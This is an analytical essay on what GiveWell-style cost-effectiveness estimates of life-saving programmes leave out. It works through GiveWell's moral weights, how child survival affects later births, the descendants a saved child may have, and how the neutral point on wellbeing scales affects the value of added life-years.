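# The effects of saving lives in poor countries that cost-effectiveness estimates leave out

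## What a cost-effectiveness estimate of saving lives counts and omits

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares health and aid programmes by how much good they do per dollar. For programmes that save lives, analysts usually measure that good in deaths averted. A programme averts a death when it delays one that would otherwise have happened at a given age. If a bed net saves a toddler from dying of malaria, the analyst counts one death averted, even though the child will still die one day, perhaps at seventy.

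That toddler's survival has many other effects. The parents may later have fewer children than they would have had if the toddler had died. The survivor will eat, go to school, work, use energy, and probably have children. Standard estimates leave out nearly all of this, and they assume that the added years are good for the survivor. Demographers, economists and moral philosophers have studied some of what is missing. They disagree about how large some of the effects are, and about whether a few of them are good or bad.

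GiveWell, an American nonprofit that evaluates charities and steers donations to the best it finds, publishes its calculations in unusual detail, so they are the easiest place to see what a cost-effectiveness estimate counts and omits. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, it directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026, and it expects that year's grants to save about 86,000 lives.

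### Scoring a malaria programme

In seasonal malaria chemoprevention, distributors give young children a course of antimalarial medicine each month during the rainy season, whether or not the children are ill. To judge the cost-effectiveness of such a programme, an analyst first estimates how many children of each age would die of malaria without it. GiveWell usually takes the ages at death from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute that estimates causes of death worldwide. The analyst then estimates the share of those deaths that the programme prevents, which depends on how well the medicine works and how many children take it who would otherwise have gone without.

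Each death averted then gets a moral weight, the number an evaluator assigns to an outcome so as to compare it with unlike outcomes. GiveWell states its weights in units of value, one unit being the good of doubling one person's consumption for one year. The whole calculation is:

value per dollar = (sum over ages of [deaths expected × share averted × moral weight] + other benefits) ÷ cost

GiveWell (2025) lists weights of 84 for a newborn, 127 for ages one to four and a peak of 134 for ages five to nine. The weights then fall to 86 at forty and 12 for people over eighty. GiveWell last revised the list in July 2025 and mentions no new weights in the September 2026 edition of its guide to its cost-effectiveness models, so these appear to be current.

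GiveWell gives the example of a programme in Nigeria that averts the deaths of 100 children at an average age of one. At 127 units of value per death averted, the programme produces 12,700 units.

That figure covers only averted deaths. A full model also counts prevented illness, at 2.3 units for each year of healthy life that would have been lost to disability, and later income, because children who escape malaria may earn more as adults. *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, a critique by the wellbeing research group Happier Lives Institute, puts later income at 34% of the benefit of bed nets in an earlier GiveWell model. For effects too small or too unclear to model, GiveWell makes what GiveWell (2017) calls a supplemental adjustment, raising or lowering the total by a few percent.

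GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) puts the average cost per life saved at $4,000 for the malaria medicine it funded from 2022 to 2024, with a range from around $3,500 for a grant in Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria, to $6,500 in Togo. A full course of medicine costs only about $7 per child, but nearly all the children who take it would have survived the season anyway, so averting one death takes about 570 courses. At the average cost, averting the hundred deaths takes $400,000 and involves treating about 57,000 children.

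GiveWell compares every programme with a benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar, which is the value of giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the extra consumption. At that rate, $400,000 in cash would produce 1,200 units. The malaria programme produces 12,700 units for the same money from averted deaths alone, between ten and eleven times as many. As of May 2026, GiveWell's bar for funding a programme is six times the benchmark, or 7,200 units here.

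On these figures, if everything left out came to a net loss of 5,500 units (55 per child saved), the programme would drop to the funding bar. A loss of 11,500 would leave it no better than the benchmark, and beyond 12,700 it would do net harm. These margins are rough, because the other benefits in the full model widen them and the benchmark leaves out the effects of cash beyond consumption. GiveWell now rates the actual cash programme run by the charity GiveDirectly at three to four times the benchmark.

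### Where the 127 comes from

The estimate is only as reliable as the moral weight assigned to averting a death, and that weight has changed. For some years GiveWell invited all its staff to submit moral weights and combined the results. Some staff considered life expectancy, grief or when a child becomes fully a person, while others read philosophers or studies of what people pay to avoid risk. In early 2019 this procedure gave 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. With those weights, saving the hundred one-year-olds is worth 4,800 units, four times the benchmark, and the programme falls below today's bar unless its other benefits make up the difference.

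GiveWell's staff knew little about the lives they were valuing, so GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research nonprofit, to ask people closer to those lives. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a sample of 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked them what they would pay to lower their own or their children's risk of death. They also asked each person to choose, on behalf of the community, between programmes that save people of different ages, and between saving lives and giving out cash. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash* gives three estimates of the value of averting the death of a child under five, all between $38,000 and $115,000. GiveWell's median weights had implied $14,000.

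About 38% of respondents never chose the cash, even when interviewers raised the offer to $10 million. Any average depends heavily on how one counts their answers. They may believe that no sum outweighs a child's life, or they may not have wanted to look callous in front of an interviewer. GiveWell (2020) did not really trust the answers as a coherent picture of preferences. Among other oddities, respondents valued seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds, which looks like a result of small samples.

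GiveWell assigned 100 units to a death at any age. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) places this between a staff aggregate of 47 and a survey estimate of 230. The figure is a compromise between two sources that GiveWell only partly trusted, and neither gives a reason to choose 100 in particular.

GiveWell added the differences by age a year later, in 2020. It surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on whom they would rather save at various ages, without asking them to weigh deaths against income. It then blended three age curves, giving 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to the years of life lost to a death (partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight results, which were too jagged to use directly), and 10% to the views of one staff member near the staff median. It scaled the result so that the values for malaria deaths under five and malaria deaths at five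 and over averaged 100. GiveWell can therefore describe a life as worth "about 100" and also use 116 for the average malaria death under five and 127 for a child aged one to four.

The general level therefore depends on the 2019 compromise, and the shape of the curve depends mostly on 70 wealthy donors. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it is based on "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments".

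In January 2025 GiveWell tried again, with a $299,083 grant to IDinsight (*IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots*, 2025). About a tenth was for a review of studies that infer people's values from their actual behaviour, and the rest was for testing better survey questions. The plan was for small pilots of fewer than twenty people each, then two of 100. IDinsight held interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March 2025 and ran the larger pilots in May and June in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, in northern India.

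IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes many attempts to get more reliable answers. Interviewers had respondents explain the question back to them, gave them time to think, and warned them that people answer imaginary choices differently from real ones. Some versions used rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of these changes made the answers more consistent than in 2019. The Kenyan results were similar to the earlier ones, and about a quarter of respondents said they would choose saving one more child over giving cash to any number of people. The new questions worked less well. When IDinsight asked respondents to weigh access to family planning for a young woman against cash for others, nearly everyone refused to name an amount of cash that would be enough. IDinsight advised GiveWell to keep the 2019 method for weighing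 lives against income.

IDinsight is more confident in the method because the two rounds agree. That seems partly right, since agreement makes it less likely that the 2019 answers were noise, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both rounds share. For example, someone who feels that a decent person never picks money over a child would feel that way in either year.

GiveWell has not changed its standard weights since the pilots. IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data on preferences in coming surveys. The contracts in GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) provide for $6 million to $20 million of survey work over three years, though the surveys it names cover topics such as bed nets, vaccination and malnutrition.

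GiveWell (2025) announced in September that it would judge programmes aimed at raising incomes as if a life were worth about 50 doublings of consumption instead of 100, and would spend up to $10 million on them in the first year. This gives survival less weight relative to income. The surveys had suggested that poor people put more weight on survival than GiveWell's staff did, so the change is hardly a response to them. GiveWell says it made the change because some of its donors, its staff and the people it serves care more about income than its standard weights allow.

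### What the score leaves out

GiveWell gives its fullest account of its omissions in its analysis of how to value contraception (GiveWell 2025). That analysis had to consider what happens when a family has one fewer child, so GiveWell also had to explain why it does not consider the equivalent effects when a child's life is saved.

| Who is affected | Omitted effect | GiveWell's treatment or reason |
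|---|---|---|
| The person saved | How well the added years go | No separate estimate; wellbeing is "tricky to measure" |
| The number of people | Later births to the parents; the survivor's own children | Listed in older models with no figure |
| The household | The same food, schooling and attention shared among more people | Under 5% of the benefit |
| The parents | Grief spared | Survey answers may already include it |
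| The parents | Support in old age | For averted births, GiveWell assumes that short-run hardship offsets it |
| The economy | A different balance of workers and dependants | Absent from its other models; effect uncertain |
| The economy | More people to have ideas, and larger markets | Absent from its other models; intractable |
| Society | Wider changes that follow lower child mortality | Hard to quantify and compare |
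| The environment | Pressure from a larger population | Absent from its other models; hard to quantify; more science may offset it |
| Animals | More or fewer animals on farms and in the wild | Not on GiveWell's list of exclusions |

The entry on grief comes from a staff reply to a reader's comment on GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*. Most of the other entries come from the contraception analysis, in which GiveWell also assigns no value, positive or negative, to the lives that contraception prevents.

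GiveWell's most common reason for leaving effects out is consistency. Its contraception model omits the environment and economic growth because its models of saving children omit them. This makes sense when comparing some life-saving programs. Suppose the true value of averting a one-year-old's death is 127 + x, where x is the value of everything omitted. If x is the same for bed nets and malaria medicine, ignoring it cannot change which is more cost-effective. But the cash benchmark includes no averted deaths, so x does not apply to it, and ignoring x misstates the value of averting a death relative to raising incomes by the full amount of x.

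Comparing a life-saving programme with a contraception programme doubles the error from leaving out environmental damage, even if it is left out of both estimates, because one programme adds people and the other prevents births. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional person does 10 units of environmental damage. Leaving this out overrates a programme that adds one person by 10 units and underrates a programme that prevents one birth by 10, so the estimated difference between them is off by 20.

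Difficulty in estimating an effect justifies a wide range, but not omitting the effect, which amounts to counting it as zero. GiveWell took difficulty and consistency into account in an older version of its spreadsheets. Sanjay Joshi, of the charity-analysis group SoGive, reproduced the table of unmodelled effects in an entry to a contest for criticism of GiveWell. Staff wrote down a rough guess at the size of each effect, then scored the effect from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: whether they could justify the guess objectively, how easy the effect was to model, and consistency with other analyses. They counted 10% of the guess for each point. For the possibility that malaria medicine breeds drug resistance, the guess was −10% and the score was 4 points, so the adjusted figure was −4%.

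That table lists "Effect on fertility" for malaria medicine, bed nets and vitamin A. The effect scores 1 on each criterion, so it would receive 30% credit, but the column for the guess itself contains a question mark.

Joshi objects that shrinking uncertain effects towards zero is cautious only when those effects are benefits. Shrinking an uncertain harm makes the programme look better, and the less anyone knows about the harm, the larger this distortion is. Joshi carefully modelled one such harm, the overlap between deworming campaigns and pills that people would have taken anyway, and got 11.7%, close to GiveWell's 14%, but attributed the near-match to luck. The objection applies quite strongly to the table above, because several of the missing effects could well be negative.

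GiveWell believes that many of the effects it leaves out of its contraception model are small, but that some could be large in particular places. It puts a number on only one omission from its life-saving models, the strain on household resources when a child survives. Counting it would reduce the benefit by less than 5%, or under 635 of the 12,700 units. GiveWell acknowledges that leaving it out may be inconsistent, because the contraception model counts the matching gain when a birth is averted, and that gain makes up about 30% of the model's total.

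The inconsistency is smaller than it looks from those percentages. GiveWell's contraception figures work out at roughly four units of freed resources per unwanted birth averted, which is of the same order as 5% of 127, or a little over six. The percentages differ because four units is a large share of the value of contraception but a small share of the value of a life. GiveWell also points out that when IDinsight asked families in Ghana and Kenya about the economic effects of a death, they talked about funeral costs and lost work, and did not mention having more resources for the rest of the family.

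None of these reasons covers animals. *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, asks GiveWell to explain in some detail why it neglects farmed animals. Until someone has investigated further, the post recommends favouring programmes that make lives healthier without making them much longer, such as mental health care. *PSA for vegan donors*, written by a donor after an exchange with GiveWell, also calls for including animal welfare in the moral weights, but it objects mainly to aid that hands out livestock and regards the effect of malaria prevention on meat-eating as indirect and uncertain at most.

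## Estimating how many more people there will be

GiveWell's older list of unmodelled effects has only a question mark for the effect of malaria medicine on births. Several other omitted effects, including extra food, carbon emissions and farm animals, depend on that number because it helps determine how many extra people there will be. Saving a hundred children may add well under a hundred people, because parents whose child survives may have fewer children afterwards.

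The quantity to estimate is the replacement ratio, the number of births that do not happen for each child death averted. Calling it r:

people added = deaths averted × (1 − r)

Each child saved leads to some number of fewer births, r, on average. If r is 0, each child saved adds one person to the population. If r is 1, saving children does not change the population's size, and if r is above 1, it makes the population smaller than it would have been. Whether having fewer births is a loss is a separate, moral question.

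Some prominent people and organisations have supported ratios above 1. Hans Rosling, the Swedish doctor known for his talks on global statistics, said in 2010 that population growth would stop only if more children survived. In its 2014 annual letter, the Gates Foundation called it a myth that saving lives leads to overpopulation. *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility* (Wilde, Apouey and colleagues, 2020) cites both as examples of a common belief among aid organisations. According to GiveWell's *David Roodman’s draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, people who worried that bed nets would cause overpopulation often got this answer, but GiveWell did not know whether it was true, so it commissioned the economist David Roodman to find out. His review, *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), covers the evidence up to that year.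 He posted it again in 2020.

### How a child's survival changes later births

The simplest link is deliberate replacement. A couple who want four children may have another if one dies, but stop at four if all of them live. If every couple had a firm target and could reach it, r would be exactly 1. Where couples don't try to limit how many children they have, they don't decide to have another because one died, so this link doesn't apply.

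Parents may also have extra children in advance, as insurance. Suppose a couple want to be 99% sure that at least one child reaches fifteen. In the early 1950s, by Roodman's figures, 29% of children in developing countries died before that age. At that rate the couple need four births and lose 1.16 children on average. By 2005–10 the figure was 8%, so they need only two births and lose 0.16 children on average. Deaths have fallen by one and births by two, so r is 2. The couple end up with an average of 1.84 surviving children instead of 2.84. Rosling's claim depends on an effect like this, since replacement alone cannot raise r above 1.

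A third link doesn't depend on parents' decisions. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a mother whose baby dies becomes fertile again sooner. *Relationships between infant mortality, birth spacing and fertility in Matlab, Bangladesh* cites a finding that an infant's death cut the median wait until the next birth from 37 months to 24. Some of that reduction will come from parents choosing to have another child sooner. The biological effect should fade as a child is weaned, so it probably matters less when a one-year-old dies than when a newborn does.

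Better health among women has the opposite effect. Malaria causes miscarriages and stillbirths, especially in first pregnancies, so protecting women from it raises births. Bed nets can protect mothers as well as children, but seasonal chemoprevention is given only to young children, so it should have little of this effect. Estimates based on bed nets may therefore not apply to it.

Deaths can also affect fertility in smaller ways. N-IUSSP's *Unpacking the mortality-fertility link in Malawi* describes how a woman may have to travel suddenly to the funeral of a relative or friend, which can interrupt her contraceptive routine and lead to an unintended pregnancy.

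### Why comparing countries misleads

In developing countries as a group, lifetime births per woman fell from 6.1 in the early 1950s to 2.7 in 2005–10. Over the same period, the number of children the average woman lost before they turned fifteen fell from 1.8 to 0.21. Dividing the first fall by the second gives about two fewer births for each fewer child death. Comparing countries with one another in 1990 gives about four fewer births.

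Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose 15% of children die everywhere and that deaths have no effect on births. Women with eight children will lose 1.2 on average, and women with four will lose 0.6. Someone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that each death averted prevents nearly seven births.

Higher birth rates also raise death rates, because babies born to very young mothers, or soon after a sibling, die more often. Education for women, higher incomes and competent governments can lower both rates.

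Economists have tried to avoid this problem by using instruments, which are factors that affect child deaths but have no other connection with births. If births vary with an instrument, child deaths must be the reason. Paul Schultz used the calories available per person in each country and got a ratio of more than 5. Conley, McCord and Sachs used how well a country's climate suits malaria and got about 2. Lorentzen, McMillan and Wacziarg added other features of geography and got about 3.

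All these results assume that the instrument affects births only through child mortality, which is hard to believe. Malaria thrives in the tropics, and tropical countries are poorer and have larger families for many reasons. Roodman also finds it implausible that saving one child prevents five births, and suspects that these studies mostly reproduce the raw correlation. That seems right, especially since the three ratios fall on either side of the one given by a straight line drawn through the 1990 graph.

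*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) finds that child mortality accounts for 78% of the variation in fertility between countries in 2010. But the fall in child mortality between 1960 and 2010 accounts for only 6% of the variation in how much fertility fell over that period. Fertility fell less than progress in health and income would predict in most of sub-Saharan Africa, and more in parts of Asia and Latin America.

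Giving What We Can's *Development, Population Growth and the Mortality-Fertility Link* (2015) gives figures for Bangladesh and Niger. In Bangladesh, deaths before age five fell from 198 to 144 per thousand births between 1980 and 1990, and births per woman fell from 6.4 to 4.6. In Niger, deaths fell further between 1998 and 2008, from 245 to 141 per thousand, but births per woman fell only from 7.8 to 7.6. Dividing the fall in births per woman by the fall in child deaths per woman gives a ratio of about 3 for Bangladesh and 0.25 for Niger. Neither ratio is a believable estimate of how much lower child mortality reduces births, and this crude method can evidently produce almost any answer.

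Following countries over time is better, because it removes the effects of anything fixed about a country, such as its climate. Murtin studied 70 countries, with data for some going back to 1870, and controlled for each country's birth rate a decade earlier. The immediate ratio is about 1, but it rises to between 2 and 4 if infant mortality falls permanently. Roodman found technical faults in this analysis and still suspects that other causes affect the result.

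Herzer, Strulik and Vollmer asked the more modest question of how the birth rate changes after the death rate departs from its expected path. Across 20 countries from 1900 to 1999, each reduction of one death was followed by about 0.8 fewer births over roughly a generation. Roodman gives this study more credence than the others because they describe what follows a change in the death rate and don't claim to have isolated a cause. But nearly all of the countries are now rich or middle-income, and none is in Africa.

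### What families do after a child dies

Household surveys that record each woman's births and her children's deaths provide more direct evidence on the decision to have another child. Bhalotra and van Soest used data on about 30,000 births in 7,300 households in Uttar Pradesh, a poor state in northern India, from 1963 to 1999. They built a statistical model in which a newborn's death can affect whether the mother has another child and how soon. In their simulations, women had an average of 4.13 births with these effects included and 3.99 with all of them removed.

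Roodman uses these simulations to estimate the ratio of extra births to newborn deaths. He gets 0.52 if deaths explain the whole difference, or 0.37 if he counts only births that follow a death in the same family. The true ratio could be half as large, because families that lose newborns may also lose older children, whose deaths the calculation leaves out.

Hossain, Phillips and LeGrand followed 8,000 women in Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, from 1982 to 1993. They separated the breastfeeding effect from deliberate replacement by comparing deaths at different ages. The death of the youngest baby multiplied the mother's monthly chance of conceiving by about 60, and the death of an older child by about 6. So the breastfeeding effect can be large when the child is very young.

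As a check, the researchers also looked at children who died in the year after the next pregnancy, too late to have caused it. Those deaths were associated with a chance of conceiving almost ten times as high. Something else, perhaps poverty, must be raising both births and deaths in the same families, and simpler studies that ignore it will overstate replacement.

There is less evidence from West Africa, and it points to lower ratios. Binka, Bawah and Hossain had records for 43,000 women in Navrongo, in northern Ghana, and found that losing a child did not change the odds of having another, but they released only an incomplete three-page conference summary. Older studies that Roodman quotes but did not check put the ratio at about 0.2 in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire in the 1980s, 0.3 in Colombia, and 0.56 to 0.73 in rural Sudan. In Brazil it rose from 0.44 among women with no schooling to 0.98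 among those with five or more years. A Nigerian study using a 1985 sample from what was then Bendel state found a response, but the summary that Roodman quotes does not give its size.

### Whether parents insure against deaths they expect

Family studies mostly measure what parents do after losing a child. They are worse at detecting whether a whole community has fewer children because childhood has become safer, which is the response that could raise r above 1.

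Two studies, each covering about a dozen African countries, found that women without HIV had no more children in regions badly affected by the virus than elsewhere. Roodman takes this as evidence against any deliberate response to local mortality. The evidence is fairly weak here, because HIV killed mainly adults, and parents who have extra children in case one dies would care about deaths among children.

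In *Infant mortality expectation and fertility behavior in rural Malawi*, Delavande, Kohler and Vergili (2026) asked people how likely they thought infants were to die. Expecting infant mortality to be ten percentage points higher raised the chance of having a child in the next two years by 14 percentage points, from a baseline of 39%. To rule out some other explanations, they used only the part of people's expectations that varied with local parents' reports of their children's health.

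Taken at face value, this is an enormous effect, since fourteen points out of 39 is a little over a third of all births. A woman who would otherwise have five children, and who responded this strongly throughout her fertile years, would have 1.8 fewer if she expected mortality to be ten points lower. If mortality really did fall by ten points, half a child in every five would be saved. Dividing 1.8 by 0.5 gives an r of 3.6, similar to the estimates from the cross-country studies that Roodman distrusts.

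There are good reasons to hesitate before using it. A two-year window is too short to show whether parents are having fewer children or having them later. Parents with sickly children may also change their plans for reasons unrelated to expected deaths. *The Impact of Childhood Mortality on Fertility in Rural Tanzania* also finds signs of insurance, but finds that it is weaker than replacement.

Parents may also not notice the effect of a malaria programme. About 570 courses of seasonal medicine avert one death, so even five seasons lower a child's risk by less than one percentage point. But if the parents of those 570 children felt even slightly safer and had one fewer birth between them, r would rise by 1. Surveys are unlikely to detect a change that small, so the upper end of the range will probably remain uncertain.

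### Births after malaria control

Sri Lanka nearly eradicated malaria in the late 1940s by spraying with the insecticide DDT. Adrienne Lucas used the birth histories of 6,810 women to compare births in districts that had had a lot of malaria with births in districts that had had little. Before the spraying, the trends were similar. Soon afterwards, births rose in the high-malaria districts relative to the others, and stayed higher for nearly two decades.

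The increase is clear in first births but not in later ones. Malaria endangers first pregnancies most, so the likely explanation is fewer miscarriages and stillbirths. This is good evidence that eradicating malaria raised births, but it does not show how parents respond when a child survives.

Wilde and colleagues studied the much larger distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa. They combined surveys of about 833,000 women and 1.1 million children in 35 countries with maps of malaria and net use from 2000 to 2014, and compared changes across 365 regions. If nets work by preventing malaria, the same increase in net use should have a larger effect where malaria used to be common.

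The comparison is fair only if nets did not go first to places where births or deaths were already changing unusually fast. The distribution seems to have been haphazard enough to meet this condition. In Nigeria, for example, every region went from no net use to between 10% and 30% within the same year. Across the whole sample, regions with more malaria did not end up with more nets.

Wilde and colleagues estimate that when net use rises from zero to half the population in a region with average malaria, the chance of dying before age five falls from 10.5% to 9.3%, a drop of 11.5%. They also estimate that the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, rises by 0.71 from a base of 5.12.

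That increase is far too large to be a response to children surviving. Women have about five births each, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points in mortality saves 0.06 children per woman. If the extra 0.71 births were permanent, there would be nearly twelve additional births for each death averted.

However, when Wilde and colleagues followed the effect year by year, the rise in births lasted one to three years, and then the effect became negative. A simpler version of their analysis, based only on whether a campaign had begun, also gives much lower estimates. It finds 0.23 more births for women with primary education and 0.2 fewer for women without, compared with increases of 0.99 and 0.34 in the main version.

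Women may have brought forward births they were going to have anyway, or conceived more easily once they were healthier. The surveys also show more women sexually active after the campaigns, more using contraception and fewer wanting another child. Accidental pregnancies could explain some of these findings. But births rose more among women with more say in household decisions and among those who had no unmet need for contraception, which looks more like a change in timing. Nobody will know how the campaigns affected the total number of children these women have until they have finished having them.

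Most of the extra births in Sri Lanka and in the bed-net study are probably irrelevant to a programme that gives medicine only to children. But they are a reason to expect bed nets to increase the population by more than the number of deaths averted, at least for a few years.

### Does saving children slow population growth?

Roodman's reading of the main studies gives the following ratios. A negative ratio means that births rose.

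| Evidence | Setting | Births prevented per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between countries | Developing and other countries, 1960–2004 | 2 to 5 |
| Changes within countries (Murtin) | 70 countries, 1870–2000 | 2 to 4 |
| Changes within countries (Herzer and co-authors) | 20 mostly richer countries, 1900–99 | 0.8 |
| Family histories | Uttar Pradesh, 1963–99 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Family histories | Northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | About 0 |
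| Malaria eradication | Sri Lanka, 1940s | Negative, size unclear |

Only the methods most likely to confuse correlation with causation give estimates of r above 1. Roodman concludes that r depends on context and is rarely greater than 1. Where women have about two children, most couples have a family size in mind and the means to reach it, so r should be close to 1. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples did not appear to limit births much, Roodman suggests 0.5 or 0.33, mainly because of breastfeeding.

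None of the studies Roodman reviewed is both relevant and beyond challenge, and the conclusion rests partly on general knowledge of how family planning spreads. But the better studies are consistent with it. Replacement is nearly complete in the richer countries, partial in Uttar Pradesh and absent in northern Ghana.

So Rosling's claim is wrong about what happens when a charity saves one more child in a high-fertility country. Saving that child most likely adds to the population. GiveWell concluded much the same from the review, that saving lives probably speeds up population growth somewhat when contraception is hard to get and nothing else improves.

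A weaker claim is that birth rates fall only after child mortality does. Giving What We Can states that no country has ever had a fall in fertility without an earlier fall in mortality. France appears to be a counterexample, since Gobbi and colleagues date its decline in births to the mid-eighteenth century, before mortality began to fall. In England mortality did fall first, but births didn't fall until more than 150 years later, which is a long delay if parents were responding to lower mortality.

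Lower child mortality may still have helped reduce births per woman, which have fallen by 3.4 in developing countries since the 1950s. Roodman calculates that if r was never above 1, fewer child deaths explain at most 1.6 of that fall. Education, economic growth and family planning would have to explain the rest.

West Africa has yet to show even the broad pattern that Rosling had in mind. *The role of mortality in fertility transition studies* (Skirbekk and Spoorenberg, 2025) counts only the children who survive to the age of parenthood. Worldwide, that number fell from 3.36 per woman in 1950 to 2.13 in 2023. In Western and Middle Africa it has risen since 1950, because gains in survival have so far outweighed the fall in births.

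### A figure for the hundred children in Nigeria

Averting 100 deaths adds no people in the long run if r is 1, 50 if r is 0.5, and 67 if r is 0.33.

Nigeria falls between Roodman's two contexts. Its women have between four and five children on average, well above two but below the level in Niger. Among the better studies, the closest match is probably the one from Uttar Pradesh, which had 4.39 births per woman in 2004, after a long decline. The ratios found there, 0.37 to 0.52, would mean 48 to 63 extra people.

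The Indian figures are for newborns, whose deaths have the strongest biological effect on the mother, so r should be somewhat lower for one-year-olds. But family studies miss most of any insurance effect, which would make r higher. About 0.5 seems a reasonable central guess, though anything from 0.2 to 1 is hard to exclude. Northern Nigeria, where seasonal chemoprevention mostly takes place, has larger families than the south, which is a reason to lean towards the lower half of the range.

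Roodman attributes low ratios partly to poor access to contraception, which would suggest that r will rise as clinics and pharmacies improve. This is less certain after a trial in Burkina Faso, where free contraception made almost no difference to births. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024; published in the *American Economic Review*, August 2025) reports the results. The most likely reason is that most couples there want large families. If so, cheaper contraception will do little to raise r until they want fewer children. But Gobbi and colleagues cite a review in which family planning programmes cut births by 5% to 35%, with the largest effects where they combined contraception with better child health and intensive publicity.

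Even if r is exactly 1, the population is larger for a while, because the saved child is alive during the years before the replacement would have been born. With a gap of two years, as in Bangladesh after an infant's death, saving the hundred children adds about 200 person-years. It also adds slightly more people than the formula implies, because some of the replacement babies would have died in infancy.

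### The descendants over a century

The survivors will have children of their own. Shulman (2018), in *Flow-through effects of saving a life through the ages on life-years lived*, argues that saving a life in the distant past added far more people to later history than saving one today will, because the population has grown so much in between. The same reasoning works forwards, one generation at a time:

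extra people in the next generation = extra people now × surviving children per woman ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for each child having two parents. The result is an average over girls and boys. Saving a girl may add all the children she later has, while saving a boy may add few, if other men would have fathered those children anyway.

Skirbekk and Spoorenberg recommend measuring surviving children per woman, which is approximately the total fertility rate multiplied by the chance of living to the usual age of parenthood. Nigeria's figure today is roughly 4. If it stayed there, each generation of descendants would be twice the size of the last.

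Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetime of children born today. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in a talk summarised by AEI, an American think tank, expects it to peak around 2055, as in the low-fertility scenario of the United Nations' 2024 projections. Africa's population will probably be the last to peak, but a child saved now will become a parent in the 2050s, when Nigerian families are likely to be much smaller than today.

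The table below starts with 50 extra people, which assumes an r of 0.5. It uses three illustrative paths for surviving children per woman in 30, 60 and 90 years' time. It assumes that generations are 30 years apart, that the saved children live another 65 years, and that their descendants live at least 70. For simplicity, it also assumes that all the saved children reach adulthood.

| Surviving children per woman | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | Extra person-years within the century |
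|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 4, 4, 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 22,000 |
| Gradual fall: 2.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 12,000 |
| Fast fall: 2.2, 1.6, 1.4 | 55 | 44 | 31 | 9,000 |

If fertility stays the same, there are 13 times as many great-grandchildren as there are if it falls fast, but only about two and a half times as many person-years. This is because the great-grandchildren are born around year 90 and add only ten years each before the century ends.

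The hundred saved children themselves live about 6,500 extra years. On the gradual path, the population gains nearly twice as many years of life on net, even after subtracting the lives of the children their parents would otherwise have had and of all those children's descendants.

The replacement ratio (r) affects the estimate more than the choice between the two falling paths does. On the gradual path, the total is about 16,000 person-years if r is 0.33 and almost zero if r is 1. Switching from the gradual path to the fast one reduces the total by only a quarter.

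These figures also assume that the extra people don't affect how many children others have. If they make farmland or jobs scarcer, and others respond by marrying later or having fewer children, the population increase will be smaller than estimated. The difference may be small over one generation but could be large over several, and there seems to be no good way to measure it.

After the century ends, the totals depend on whether low fertility lasts. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, model both continued low fertility and a recovery to replacement level. Earlier long-range projections had not quantified the possibility of a recovery. On the fast path, if women keep having 1.4 surviving children each, every generation is 30% smaller than the one before, and the 31 great-grandchildren have only about 70 descendants in total. If fertility recovers to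 two surviving children per woman, there will be another 31 descendants in every generation for as long as there are people.

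## Judging whether the added years are good for the person who lives them

The hundred children saved in Nigeria will live about 6,500 extra years between them. GiveWell counts those years as a benefit to the children but doesn't separately estimate how good the years are. Many of the children will grow up in extreme poverty, and some will spend long periods hungry or ill.

Wellbeing researchers make the hidden assumption visible with a subtraction:

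value of a year of life = life satisfaction − neutral point

People rate their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The neutral point is the rating at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Someone who rates their life at 6 gains 4 WELLBYs from another year if the neutral point is 2, and 1 if it is 5. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) try neutral points from 0 to 5 in *The elephant in the bednet*, a report for the Happier Lives Institute. In their estimates, saving lives becomes steadily less valuable as the neutral point rises.

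The table shows the result for two average ratings. The higher, 4.5, is close to the national average in Ghana and Burkina Faso. The lower, 2.2, comes from interviews with poor people in Ghana and Kenya.

| Neutral point | Value of a year rated 4.5 | Value of a year rated 2.2 | 6,500 years rated 4.5 | 6,500 years rated 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 29,250 | 14,300 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 26,000 | 11,050 |
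| 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 16,250 | 1,300 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.8 | −3,250 | −18,200 |

An added year counts as bad for the person once the neutral point is higher than their own rating, but it can lose most of its value before that. Raising the neutral point from 0.5 to 2 removes about three eighths of the value of a year rated 4.5, and nearly nine tenths of the value of a year rated 2.2.

Converting GiveWell's units of value into WELLBYs lets us estimate how far above neutral the years must be for the malaria programme to be worth funding. According to IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019), a companion to its survey in Ghana and Kenya, people with twice the consumption rate their lives about 0.4 points higher. If the extra consumption causes the difference, one unit is worth about 0.4 WELLBYs. GiveWell's funding bar of 7,200 units is then 2,880 WELLBYs, which the children reach if their years average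 0.44 points above neutral. The years need to average only 0.07 points above neutral to match the cash benchmark, and about 0.8 points to be worth the full 12,700 units.
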